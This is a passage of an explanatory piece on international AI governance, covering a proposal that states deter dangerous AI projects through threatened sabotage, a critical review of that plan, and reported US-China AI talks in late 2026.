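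Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states may sabotage one another's most threatening AI projects even without a treaty, and that fear of sabotage could deter a state from trying to dominate the world through AI. To make escalation less likely, they propose that governments agree on a ladder of responses, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

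Putting data centres in remote places would reduce deaths, but a government could still mistake ordinary computing for a forbidden project. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of Plan A, argues that nuclear deterrence is different because radar can show that missiles are on their way. No instrument gives such a clear warning about AI, and experts may disagree about what they are seeing. The review also asks whether the plan is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", objecting that it has no procedure for settling disputes beyond having the two presidents bargain and threaten.

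The same review warns that a country could use the threat for other purposes. For instance, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centres. Kokotajlo replied that his team would welcome better rules, but that even without them the plan would be preferable to no agreement.

Checking whether a listed model is still running is easier than judging whether new research is dangerous. An agreed rollback could therefore cause fewer false alarms than Plan A's threat, if the penalty for a violation was small and easy to reverse.

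### The American and Chinese talks in late 2026

The two governments were still far from such terms. In September 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control.

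By early December, neither government had published a proposed compute cap or any terms for withdrawing existing models. The incident channel could still help a later agreement, because a state that saw signs of a withdrawn model running abroad could use the channel to ask about it before switching its own withdrawn models back on.
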